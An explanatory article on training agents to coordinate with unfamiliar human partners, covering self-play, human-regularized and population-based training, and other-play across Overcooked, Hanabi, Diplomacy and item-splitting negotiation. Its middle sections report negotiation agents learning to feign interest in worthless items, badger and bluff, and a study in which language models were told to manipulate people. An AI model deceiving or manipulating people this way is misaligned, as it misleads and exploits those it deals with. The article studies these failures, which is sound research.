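# Human-regularized and population-based training: building strategies that hold up against people

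## Why strategies learned in self-play can fail with people

Human-regularized training and population-based training both prepare an artificial agent to act alongside people it has never met. The easiest way to train an agent is in simulation, with a copy of itself as its partner. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, but they often do badly with people on tasks that require cooperation, even when they do very well with each other. To address this, population-based training has the agent practise with a wider range of partners, and human-regularized training keeps its behaviour close to recorded human behaviour. A third remedy, other-play, changes the training so that the agent cannot rely on arbitrary choices that only its own copy would share.

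### Policy, reward and self-play

An agent acts on a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The environment returns a number, the reward, in response to the agent's actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected sum of rewards. When there is a second player, the reward depends on both policies. For example, two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must choose a side to keep to. Each cell below gives driver A's reward, then driver B's.

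| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B keeps right nine times in ten. A then earns 0.9 on average by always keeping right and 0.1 by always keeping left, so A's best response is to always keep right. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given partner or set of partners. When every player's policy is a best response to the others', the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The table has two good equilibria, in which both drivers keep left or both keep right, and a poor one in which both toss a coin and earn 0.5 on average.

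Self-play trains an agent with or against copies of itself. In a simple driving game, two drivers each get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. If a driver starts out choosing left 52% of the time and is paired with a copy of itself, left has an expected reward of 0.52 and right 0.48. Learning therefore moves both copies towards left, which raises the expected reward for left further, until both always choose left and get the full reward. A run that starts at 48% left ends with both copies always choosing right. When a driver from one run is paired with a driver from the other, neither gets any reward.

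Which side of the road to drive on is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if everyone makes the same one. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten agents with a limited field of view to steer through a simulated grid of roads to their goals. Separate training runs settled on two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower rewards with agents that had learned the other convention.

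### The minimax guarantee and where it ends

Self-play did so well at chess because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which the opponent gains exactly what the agent loses. Let u(π, ρ) be the agent's expected reward when it plays policy π and its opponent plays ρ, and suppose self-play has converged to an equilibrium (π\*, ρ\*) worth v to the agent. Since ρ\* is the opponent's best response, it makes u as low as possible against π\*, so u(π\*, ρ) ≥ v for any other opponent, human or not. This minimax guarantee means that in a balanced game the agent will not lose on average against any opponent. The agent needs no knowledge of people to get it, and it does not matter which equilibrium training finds. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that equilibria in these games are interchangeable, so each player can follow a different one without doing worse.

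When both players receive the same reward, the partner's best response ρ\* maximizes u, so the inequality reverses: u(π\*, ρ) ≤ v for every other partner. The value v is now the most the agent can expect from π\*, rather than the least. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the reversal with two toy games. In the competitive game, the agent plans on a reward of 3 but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it plans on 8, but the person's mistake leaves both players with 1, the worst result available.

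A strategy learned in self-play can fail with people who make no mistakes, because they may follow a different convention, such as driving on the other side of the road. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that in games involving cooperation, self-play doesn't guarantee good performance with people even with infinite compute and memory, because there may be arbitrarily many conventions and people may use only a small subset of them. Its clearest example is language, since agents that invented a code from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to two strangers choosing among near-identical levers. It calls the general task zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a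 partner never met in training, with no chance to agree on conventions first.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice, because it holds only for a fully converged policy and real training stops before that point. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a self-play agent called DORA on a two-player variant of the board game Diplomacy. Over 26 games against top human players, it had an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. A second agent, trained only to beat a frozen copy of DORA, won 90.5% of its games against that copy. An agent can evidently beat top human players and still have large weaknesses. Self-play has also worked well in six-player poker, a highly adversarial game where the guarantee does not apply. So the number of players seems to matter less than how much each player depends on the others' cooperation.

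### Three test games

Most of the evidence on human partners comes from three games, which differ in how much the players' interests align and how much they can communicate.

Overcooked is a cooperative cooking game on a small grid. In Carroll and colleagues' version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, and the hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. How hard this is depends on the layout. One layout is a cramped room, another is a ring that the cooks must circle in the same direction, and a third splits the kitchen so that neither cook can finish a soup alone.

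Carroll and colleagues put agents in these kitchens with 60 people recruited online. Self-play agents earned significantly less than agents trained with a simulated human. In one layout, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring layout, agents moved as if everyone would go the same way, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call such agents "brittle and stubborn collaborators" in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. The self-play agents' deficit was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because real people learned the agent's habits and adapted to them.

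Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who share one score. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to play each colour in order, starting from 1. Players see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens and points out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. Losing the third ends the game with a score of zero. Otherwise, the team scores a point for each card placed, up to 25. There are too few tokens to describe every card fully, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content.

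That extra content is convention, and it differs between training runs. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used a colour hint to mean that its partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. Both kinds of agent scored 20 or more with themselves, but scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, in some cases to about zero. Newer agents play much better but still score lower with unfamiliar partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard self-play method scored 24.5 points with itself, 15.6 with agents from other runs, 13.6 with bots trained on human games and 4.0 with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions. The last two kinds of partner stand in for fairly expert human players.

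People use only a small part of the range of conventions possible in Hanabi. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 147,621 games from one popular website. All of them followed a single family of conventions, which players learn from a shared guide and mix according to their skill. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared games from the same site with agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that controls how much an agent may read into its partner's past actions. They found that people make good use of hints that point to one card but are really about another, which none of the agents learned to do. The most advanced of these agents still averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 in the human games, so people's better use of these hints was not simply a matter of greater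 skill. This community teaches its conventions deliberately, and casual players may well share fewer of them.

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of conquest on a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, which support the players' armies and fleets, and the first player to hold 18 wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit may hold, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including a rival's. Players rarely get far alone, so they form alliances, but these break because only one player can win outright. This makes Diplomacy a mixed-motive game, in which players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the full game, players negotiate by message between turns, and their promises are not binding. In the "no-press" variant, players cannot send messages and can signal only through their orders.

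Diplomacy games often end in a draw, which researchers usually score by sum of squares. A player with C supply centres receives C² divided by the sum of the squares of all players' centres. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 1/7 each, or about 14.3%, which is the baseline for judging any Diplomacy result.

The method that produced the superhuman two-player agent did not produce a superhuman agent for seven players. When Bakhtin and colleagues had one DORA play six copies of an agent built on human data, DORA scored 11%. One copy of the human-like agent scored 1.1% against six DORAs. One DORA playing six from another training run scored between 3% and 8%, which suggests that even two runs of the same program had learned different ways of playing. In the later tournament by Bakhtin and colleagues, DORA averaged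 13% over 50 games with human players, which is roughly an even share but far from superhuman. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

Self-play can also produce strategies that work with unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues asked large language models to write game-playing programs that would coordinate with strangers, and to refine them using only the results of self-play. On one layout of a harder version of Overcooked, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with themselves and 191 with programs from other runs, while ordinary self-play agents scored 172 and 36. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners was wider for the more capable models. Poor coordination with strangers appears to come from the objective of doing well with oneself, which rewards any private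 convention that raises the score.

### Imitating people and measuring the distance from them

Records of human play can be used to learn which conventions people follow. Behavioural cloning trains a model on these records to predict people's actions. In each situation, the model assigns a probability to every possible action, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the person took. The penalty is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.11 for 0.9. Minimizing the total penalty produces a model of human play, which can then serve as a simulated partner in training or as a reference that the agent should stay close to.

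Clones have known weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues had around 16 recorded games per kitchen, and their clones sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, until the researchers added a rule that forced a random action. In chess, Go and Diplomacy, clones play worse than the people they imitate. They are least reliable in situations missing from the recorded games, and an agent trained to maximize reward may steer them into those situations. This is one source of partner-specific exploits, which are behaviours that earn reward only because of a quirk of the training partner.

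To keep an agent near a human model, one needs a measure of distance between policies. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's policy π and a human model τ it is

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/τ(a)],

summed over the available actions a and counted in units called nats. Take a country where the human model keeps left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294, or about 0.51 nats. Always keeping right costs only 0.11 nats, always keeping left 2.30, and copying the human model exactly costs nothing. If people kept left just once in a thousand times, an agent that always did so would stand 6.9 nats away.

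Regularization subtracts λ times this distance, measured in nats, from the agent's reward. At λ = 0.1, the agent loses 0.23 for always keeping left and about 0.01 for always keeping right. The order of the two policies matters, and the coin-tosser's divergence becomes 0.37 when measured from τ to π. Bakhtin and colleagues measure from the agent's policy to the human model in their Diplomacy work, while Dizdarević and colleagues measure the other way when they train their imitation Hanabi players. In either direction, the divergence depends on how often people take an action, not on whether the action helps or harms the person on the other side.

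For any fix to self-play, we therefore need to know whether the agent remains effective when its partner is a person. We also need to know whether the fix removes exploitation or only the exploits that fail on people, leaving deception and manipulation that work on them. Experiments in Overcooked and Hanabi can help answer the first question but provide little evidence on the second, because players who share every point have little to gain by misleading each other. In Diplomacy, players can gain a great deal by misleading others, and a high score against people does not by itself show how the agent earned it.

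## Exploits of a simulated partner and exploits of people

An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward because of a quirk in how the partner acts, and that would earn less with a partner who lacked the quirk. Suppose an agent learns to haggle by practising on a scripted seller. The seller opens at $100 and takes $4 off each round, whatever the buyer does, until the price reaches $60 in the last round. The agent does best by refusing every offer before the last one. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained bargaining agents against scripts whose concessions depend on time in this way, and the agents learned to exploit them. Waiting might also work on people, if they tend to give way as a deadline approaches, but the agent's score against the script doesn't show whether it would.

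The origin of the quirk therefore matters. It may be a private convention that the agent developed with its training partner. For example, two agents that learn to negotiate with each other might come to use "hat" to mean "I accept", which would get them quick deals but confuse everyone else. Neither agent exploits the other, but their reward depends on a convention that no person shares.

An exploit may rely on a simulator flaw, a quirk that the simulated partner has and people lack, such as giving in to any demand that the agent repeats three times. An agent that relies on such a flaw scores high in training but annoys real people.

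The agent may instead be exploiting a human weakness. People usually assume that a negotiator wants what it asks for, and they may give up something valuable to get it to drop the request. A model of human behavior trained on enough negotiations is likely to copy this tendency, so an agent can learn to exploit it without training against people.

### Manipulation, hard bargaining and persuasion

Manipulation is steering a partner's choices by deceiving them or using their weaknesses, for the agent's gain. Philosophers disagree about where its boundary lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. One influential version of the first defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits deception well, but people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those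 are hard to miss. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which rejects the trickery account, summarizes it as the view that manipulation is an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. That view is hard to apply to a small neural network, which may have no view about norms.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence a person in some way if doing so raises its reward during training, so it can learn to manipulate people even if no designer wanted it to. They count a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This definition doesn't imply that the system is conscious or has moral status.

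*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as relying on open goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the other person's scrutiny. A seller who truthfully tells a buyer that the roof is new is persuading honestly. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting facts or playing on biases.

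An agent can bargain hard without changing anyone's beliefs about the facts, by asking for good terms and refusing poor ones. In *Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018), agents negotiated over six contract clauses by exchanging six-bit strings, in which each bit showed whether to include a clause. A neural network chose how many bits of the other side's last offer to change, and a fixed rule then picked the changes that most improved the agent's own score. The agents could not make false statements, and the rule left them little room to feign interest in a clause.

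Thirty-eight of the researchers' colleagues each played three games with every agent. The two agents trained on a purely selfish reward averaged 0.58 and 0.61 of the maximum score, while people got 0.44 and 0.39 against them. An agent can evidently outscore people with little more than firm offers, but firmness also led to fewer deals. The selfish agents reached a deal in 74% and 72% of games, compared with 87% and 93% for two agents whose reward required an efficient deal that benefited both sides. People earned a bonus for each game in which they outscored the agent, which may have made them more willing to refuse a deal that left them behind.

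Some behaviour is harder to classify. An agent that repeats the same demand ten times is bargaining in the ordinary way if the person gives in after concluding that it will never accept less, but it is exploiting a weakness if the person gives in because they are worn down.

Bluffing is another borderline case. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Carson considers a seller who says $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price for a house but would take $80,000. Carson argues that this is usually not a lie, because a lie requires a setting in which the speaker guarantees that the statement is true, and people rarely treat such claims as guaranteed. He considers the bluff usually permissible if the seller has good reason to think the buyer is bluffing too, and usually wrong otherwise. This defense does not extend to lying about the condition of the house. Carson also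 holds that false statements about one's plans in the board game Risk are not lies, and the same reasoning seems to cover Diplomacy.

A bluff is meant to create a false belief, even when the rules of the game allow it. The other player may then have no grounds for complaint, but an agent that learned to win by bluffing has still learned to deceive.

Not every bluff is an exploit, however. Suppose a poker player bets 1 into a pot of 1, and one such bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls wins 2 a third of the time and loses 1 otherwise, so calling averages zero, the same as folding. Knowing the player's exact policy doesn't help the opponent, so the bluff doesn't depend on a weakness in the opponent. Feigned interest in a negotiation usually does depend on a weakness, because a partner who knows about it can stop making concessions to get insincere requests withdrawn.

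### Deal or No Deal

An early experiment on negotiating in plain English produced examples of all three kinds of exploit. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of crowd workers divide five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these dialogues and trained a neural network to imitate them. This human model wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily.

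They then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which one copy of the model negotiated with another and adjusted its policy to earn more points. When both copies learned, they diverged from human language, which is how a private convention begins. The researchers therefore kept one copy fixed, so that the learner negotiated with a partner that still wrote and responded much like the crowd workers.

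After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also made one supervised update by behavioural cloning on the human dialogues. This was an early form of human regularization, because such an update reduces, on average, the KL divergence from human behaviour to the agent's policy. The ratio of the two kinds of update played a role similar to that of a regularization strength λ, which they did not set explicitly.

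Lewis and colleagues also gave some agents a way to plan. On each turn, the agent drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score. The table gives each agent's average points, counting failed negotiations as zero, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Agent | Points with the human model | Points with people | Deals with the human model | Deals with people |
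|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning greatly raised the agent's score with the simulator but slightly lowered its score with people. Lewis and colleagues present the training as an improvement with people too, but the score rose only in negotiations that ended in a deal, from an average of 6.2 to 6.4. The agent with the best simulator score failed to reach a deal with people more often than any other agent.

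Simulator flaws explain much of the gap. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly, which worked better on the model of a human partner than on people, who often preferred getting nothing to giving in. The agents using both reinforcement learning and planning also often opened a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human dialogues such openings usually came near the end, when partners rarely went on negotiating, so the model predicted that the offer would be accepted.

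The supervised updates did keep the language close to human language. The average per-word loss on held-out human messages was only about 0.07 nats higher for the agent trained by reinforcement learning than for the imitation model. An agent can therefore stay close to people's wording and still bargain in a way that makes them walk away from the negotiation.

The researchers also found what they considered deception. In one conversation with a person, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and got 10 points, while the person got 6. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases in which agents feigned interest in an item and later gave it up as a "compromise", and say that the agents learned to do this simply by pursuing their goals.

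The agent clearly asked for worthless items, but it is less clear that doing so helped. It might have got the same deal by asking for the hats from the start, and the researchers did not measure how often it used the tactic or what the tactic earned. There is some basis for calling the tactic intentional in Carroll and Chan's sense, since the agent chose messages by simulating their consequences. But those simulations predicted words and points, and there is no direct evidence that the agent represented what the person believed.

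### Practising with partners who refuse

Six years later, *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used the same task to study why this kind of training produces agents that won't concede. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a model that imitates them tends to agree however bad the terms are. In one example, the simulated partner gave up a hat worth 7 points and three balls worth 1 each in return for two books worth nothing to it. The learning agent got 8 points and had no reason to offer more. When two agents trained this way negotiated with each other, they repeated their demands until they ran out of turns.

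Chawla and colleagues tried changing the reward and changing the partner. Let x be the agent's points and y the partner's. The reward, which they took from economics, was

U = x − a · max(0, y − x) − b · max(0, x − y).

The selfish version sets a and b to zero, so only the agent's own points count. The fair version sets both to 0.75, which penalizes inequality in either direction. A deal that gives the agent 8 points and the partner 4 is worth 8 − 0.75 × 4 = 5 to the agent, less than the 6 it would get from an even split.

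The partners were the original human model, a selfish agent trained against that model, and a fair agent trained against it. Pairing each partner with each reward gave six agents. If a negotiation reached 20 messages, it counted as a failure and neither side got any points, so an agent facing a stubborn partner could learn that refusing to compromise might leave it with nothing. The researchers then collected about 100 conversations between each agent and people recruited online, each of whom took part once.

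| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Human model | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Human model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% |

The standard agent, in the first row, failed to reach a deal in about a fifth of its negotiations. Practising with a selfish partner halved that rate without any change to the agent's reward. Practising with a fair partner didn't help, probably because fair agents, like the human model, concede too easily. The fair reward kept failures low whichever partner the agent trained with.

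The benefit went mostly to the people, as the agents' own points did not differ significantly across the six versions. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, selfish agents earned more than fair ones (6.79 points against 6.28), but the negotiations where they failed to reach a deal cancelled out this advantage. People were also more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them better, though the selfish agent trained against a selfish partner came close on both measures. The point totals depend partly on the researchers' judgement, because the two sides entered deals that did not match in nearly 30% of cases, and the researchers had to correct or discard these by hand.

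Like people, and unlike the human model, the selfish partner would not accept just any deal, though it was not a realistic imitation of a person. This made stubbornness unprofitable for the agent but gave it no reason to be honest. In a published conversation with the selfish agent trained against a selfish partner, the person offered the agent four hats, worth 8 points to it, and would have kept all 10 of their own points. The agent replied that it needed the hats and the book, although the book was worth nothing to it. After another refusal, the person added a ball. The agent finished with 9 points and the person with 7.

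In a published conversation, the standard agent similarly demanded three worthless balls, and the person walked away. Two conversations are too few to show whether asking for worthless items works on people, or even whether it is a tactic or a mistake. But they show that an agent can become much better at reaching deals and still make false claims about what it needs.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that training with a variety of partners may be the best approach for an agent whose only objective is points. They tried this, but training became unstable when the partner was not fixed.

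Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, had earlier let the partner learn as well. Their agents played the same game with structured moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) instead of English. They argued that a fixed partner cannot discourage badgering, because its training data contains too little badgering for it to learn how to respond. Their method looks for moves to which the partner's model assigns a very low probability, and sends the negotiations with the least probable moves to an expert, who takes over the partner's side and finishes them. The partner then trains on the expert's replies, so if the expert refuses to give in to badgering, the partner learns to refuse too, and the agent no longer gains from badgering.

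Kwon and colleagues had 101 people negotiate with this agent, with the expert, and with agents trained by imitation alone, by reinforcement learning alone, and by reinforcement learning interleaved with supervised updates. Their agent did better relative to its human partners than the mixed agent did. It also reached more deals than the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, and more of those deals were Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither side could have gained without the other losing. The mixed agent was often too accommodating, and in one case accepted a deal that gave the person 10 points and itself none. An agent that stays close to human data also inherits the data's biases, and this data had too few examples of disagreement.

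People still outscored all the agents on average, partly because the researchers had deliberately started the agents from a poor dataset. People also outscored the expert, which was another imitation model, trained on the full human dataset. A human expert might give better corrections, but the method would still flag only surprising moves. If people often feign interest in things they don't want, an agent's doing the same won't count as surprising to the partner, and the expert may never get to correct it.

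### What tests with people can show

A simulator score counts everything that worked on the simulator, without distinguishing private conventions, simulator flaws, human weaknesses and fair arguments. The problem extends beyond negotiation to BRBot, a Diplomacy agent trained as a best response to a fixed human model, and to language models that practise on other language models playing the human side of a conversation.

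Telling the cases apart requires testing the agent with different partners. One can measure how much a particular behaviour changes the agent's reward, first against a human model the agent never trained with, then against people, and finally against people who know about the behaviour. The expected results are as follows.

| Source of the gain | With a new human model | With people | With people who know about it |
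|---|---|---|---|
| Private convention | Disappears | Disappears | May return as people learn the convention |
| Simulator flaw | Often remains | Disappears | Does not return |
| Human weakness | Often remains | Remains | Usually shrinks |
| Hard bargaining or honest persuasion | Often remains | Remains | Mostly remains |

In the last comparison, people should learn about the tactic, for example that the agent sometimes asks for items it doesn't want, but not about the agent's private values. Honest negotiators also keep their lowest acceptable price private and would do worse if they had to reveal it. The comparison won't catch every kind of manipulation, since nagging can wear people down even when they know what is going on. Lewis, Chawla and Kwon and their colleagues all tested their agents with people, but none ran this comparison, so their results are much better evidence about simulator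 flaws than about human weaknesses.

Much larger studies face a similar difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, financial or health question with a language model that had a hidden goal, while a control group read one-sided information cards. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in one version, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. They measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether people changed their beliefs or committed money. They call the second measure persuasive efficacy because a change of mind could come from manipulation or from legitimate persuasion.

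How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success, so counting false or manipulative messages doesn't show how much an agent gained from them.

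## Other-play: not relying on arbitrary conventions

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, scrambles the labels in a game, such as the names of colours, separately for each player during self-play. Private conventions that depend on those labels then stop working. The method is easy to apply because it needs no human data, but for the same reason the agent learns nothing about the conventions people use.

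### Symmetries and the other-play objective

A symmetry of a game is a way of renaming its states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the driving game, swapping "left" and "right" for both drivers is a symmetry because the rewards stay the same. In Hanabi, any permutation of the five colours is a symmetry, so there are 5! = 120 colour symmetries, including the one that changes nothing. Swapping two ranks is not a symmetry, since players must place a 1 before a 2.

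Let φ be a symmetry, and let φ(π) be the policy π after renaming. Wherever π takes action a, φ(π) takes the renamed action φ(a) in the renamed situation. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected total reward that the two players share. Self-play looks for

max J(π₁, π₂),

while other-play looks for

max E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where E_φ is the average over all symmetries, each equally likely. Renaming both policies in the same way makes no difference to the reward, but renaming only one of them breaks any convention that depends on names. Two drivers who always keep left score 1 on the self-play objective and 0.5 on the other-play objective, because half the time the renaming moves the second driver to the right.

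Every pair of policies scores 0.5 on this objective in the driving game. If the drivers keep left with probabilities p and q, they match with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q) without the swap and p(1−q) + (1−p)q with it. These add up to 1, so their average is 0.5. Other-play can't help the drivers because they have only the labels to coordinate on. It helps in games that also have a strategy that works whatever the labels are.

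To train agents on this objective, Hu and colleagues draw a random symmetry for each agent at the start of every episode. Each agent then sees and acts in its own renamed version of the same game. In Hanabi, a card that looks red to one agent may look blue to the other. If an agent starts using red hints to mean "play your first card", its partner sees a blue hint in one game and a green hint in the next, so the partner never learns the code. The learning algorithm stays the same, so designers can add other-play to any self-play method.

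### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine and gets 1.0 when paired with a copy of itself. An independently trained agent has a one-in-nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so their expected reward is about 0.11. The tenth lever gives a smaller reward, but it is the only one that both players can identify without a label.

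If the players choose the odd lever with probabilities p and q, the other-play objective is

0.9pq + (1−p)(1−q)/9.

The second term is divided by nine because renaming scrambles the nine equal levers, so two players who both choose among them match one time in nine. The objective reaches its maximum of 0.9 when p and q are both 1. In 30 training runs, other-play agents learned to pull the odd lever and earned 0.9 both with themselves and with each other.

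Practising with many self-play partners would not lead to this solution. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to choose among the nine levers, since none of those agents pulls the tenth. Other-play instead assumes that the partner is also trying to coordinate with a stranger. Neither assumption is always right, and methods that train against a population, such as fictitious co-play, suit a different kind of partner.

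### The guarantee and its assumptions

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that other-play is the best rule for designers who can't agree on labels. Suppose two designers each choose a learning rule, a procedure that takes in a game and produces a policy, and their agents then play together once. A pair of learning rules is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can gain by switching alone. Hu and colleagues claim that the meta-equilibrium with the highest reward is the one in which both designers use other-play.

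Because the game has no labels that distinguish a policy π from its renamed versions, a learning rule that can produce π must be equally likely to produce any of them. Two designers who use the same rule therefore get the average reward over independent renamings of both policies. Since only the difference between the two renamings matters, this average equals the other-play objective. A rule that maximizes this objective therefore gives the designers as much reward as any rule could.

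The result assumes that both designers know the game's symmetries and that the partner's designer also uses other-play. People have not trained with other-play and usually share labels with each other, so we can't use the theorem to predict how well an other-play agent will do with human partners.

Other-play also assumes that the players share every reward, so it doesn't address deception. In the negotiation over books, hats and balls, scrambling the item names would keep agents from using those names as a private code. But an agent could still feign interest in the item it valued least, because that tactic doesn't depend on what the items are called.

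### Hanabi with artificial and human partners

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added other-play to a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder. They also tried an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained 12 agents of each kind, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. The table gives average scores out of 25.

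| Training | With itself | With other agents of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved scores with unfamiliar agents and barely lowered scores in self-play. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, perhaps because it pushes agents to act on facts about the cards, and combining the two worked best.

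Some private conventions survived. Renaming colours prevents red and blue hints from having different meanings, but one agent used hints of every colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is just as arbitrary, but it survived because it works under all 120 ways of renaming the colours.

The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the other-play agent and one with a self-play agent that also had the card prediction task. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively, but the researchers let them keep their points in those games instead of scoring them as zero. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and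 did worse on three.

This is a large difference for such a small test, but 15.75 is not an exceptional score. An earlier hand-written agent had averaged about 15 with people, and *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. These figures come from different players and conditions, so the comparison is rough.

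The test also suggests that success with unfamiliar agents is a poor guide to success with people. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, about a point less than the average for other-play agents, but the gap was more than six points when the partners were people.

### What people thought of their partner

In 2021, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues, reported a larger test that compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it was the better player.

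Experienced players rated the other-play agent lower than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. One player scored 70 points across three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. Another complained after the agent ignored several hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Siu and colleagues point out that human players usually agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards, whereas other-play prepares an agent for a partner that does neither. Their test didn't include a self-play agent, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one. Together, the tests suggest that other-play improves on self-play but isn't clearly better than a program built on human conventions. Siu and colleagues found no significant difference, but with 29 participants they could have missed a modest one in either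 direction.

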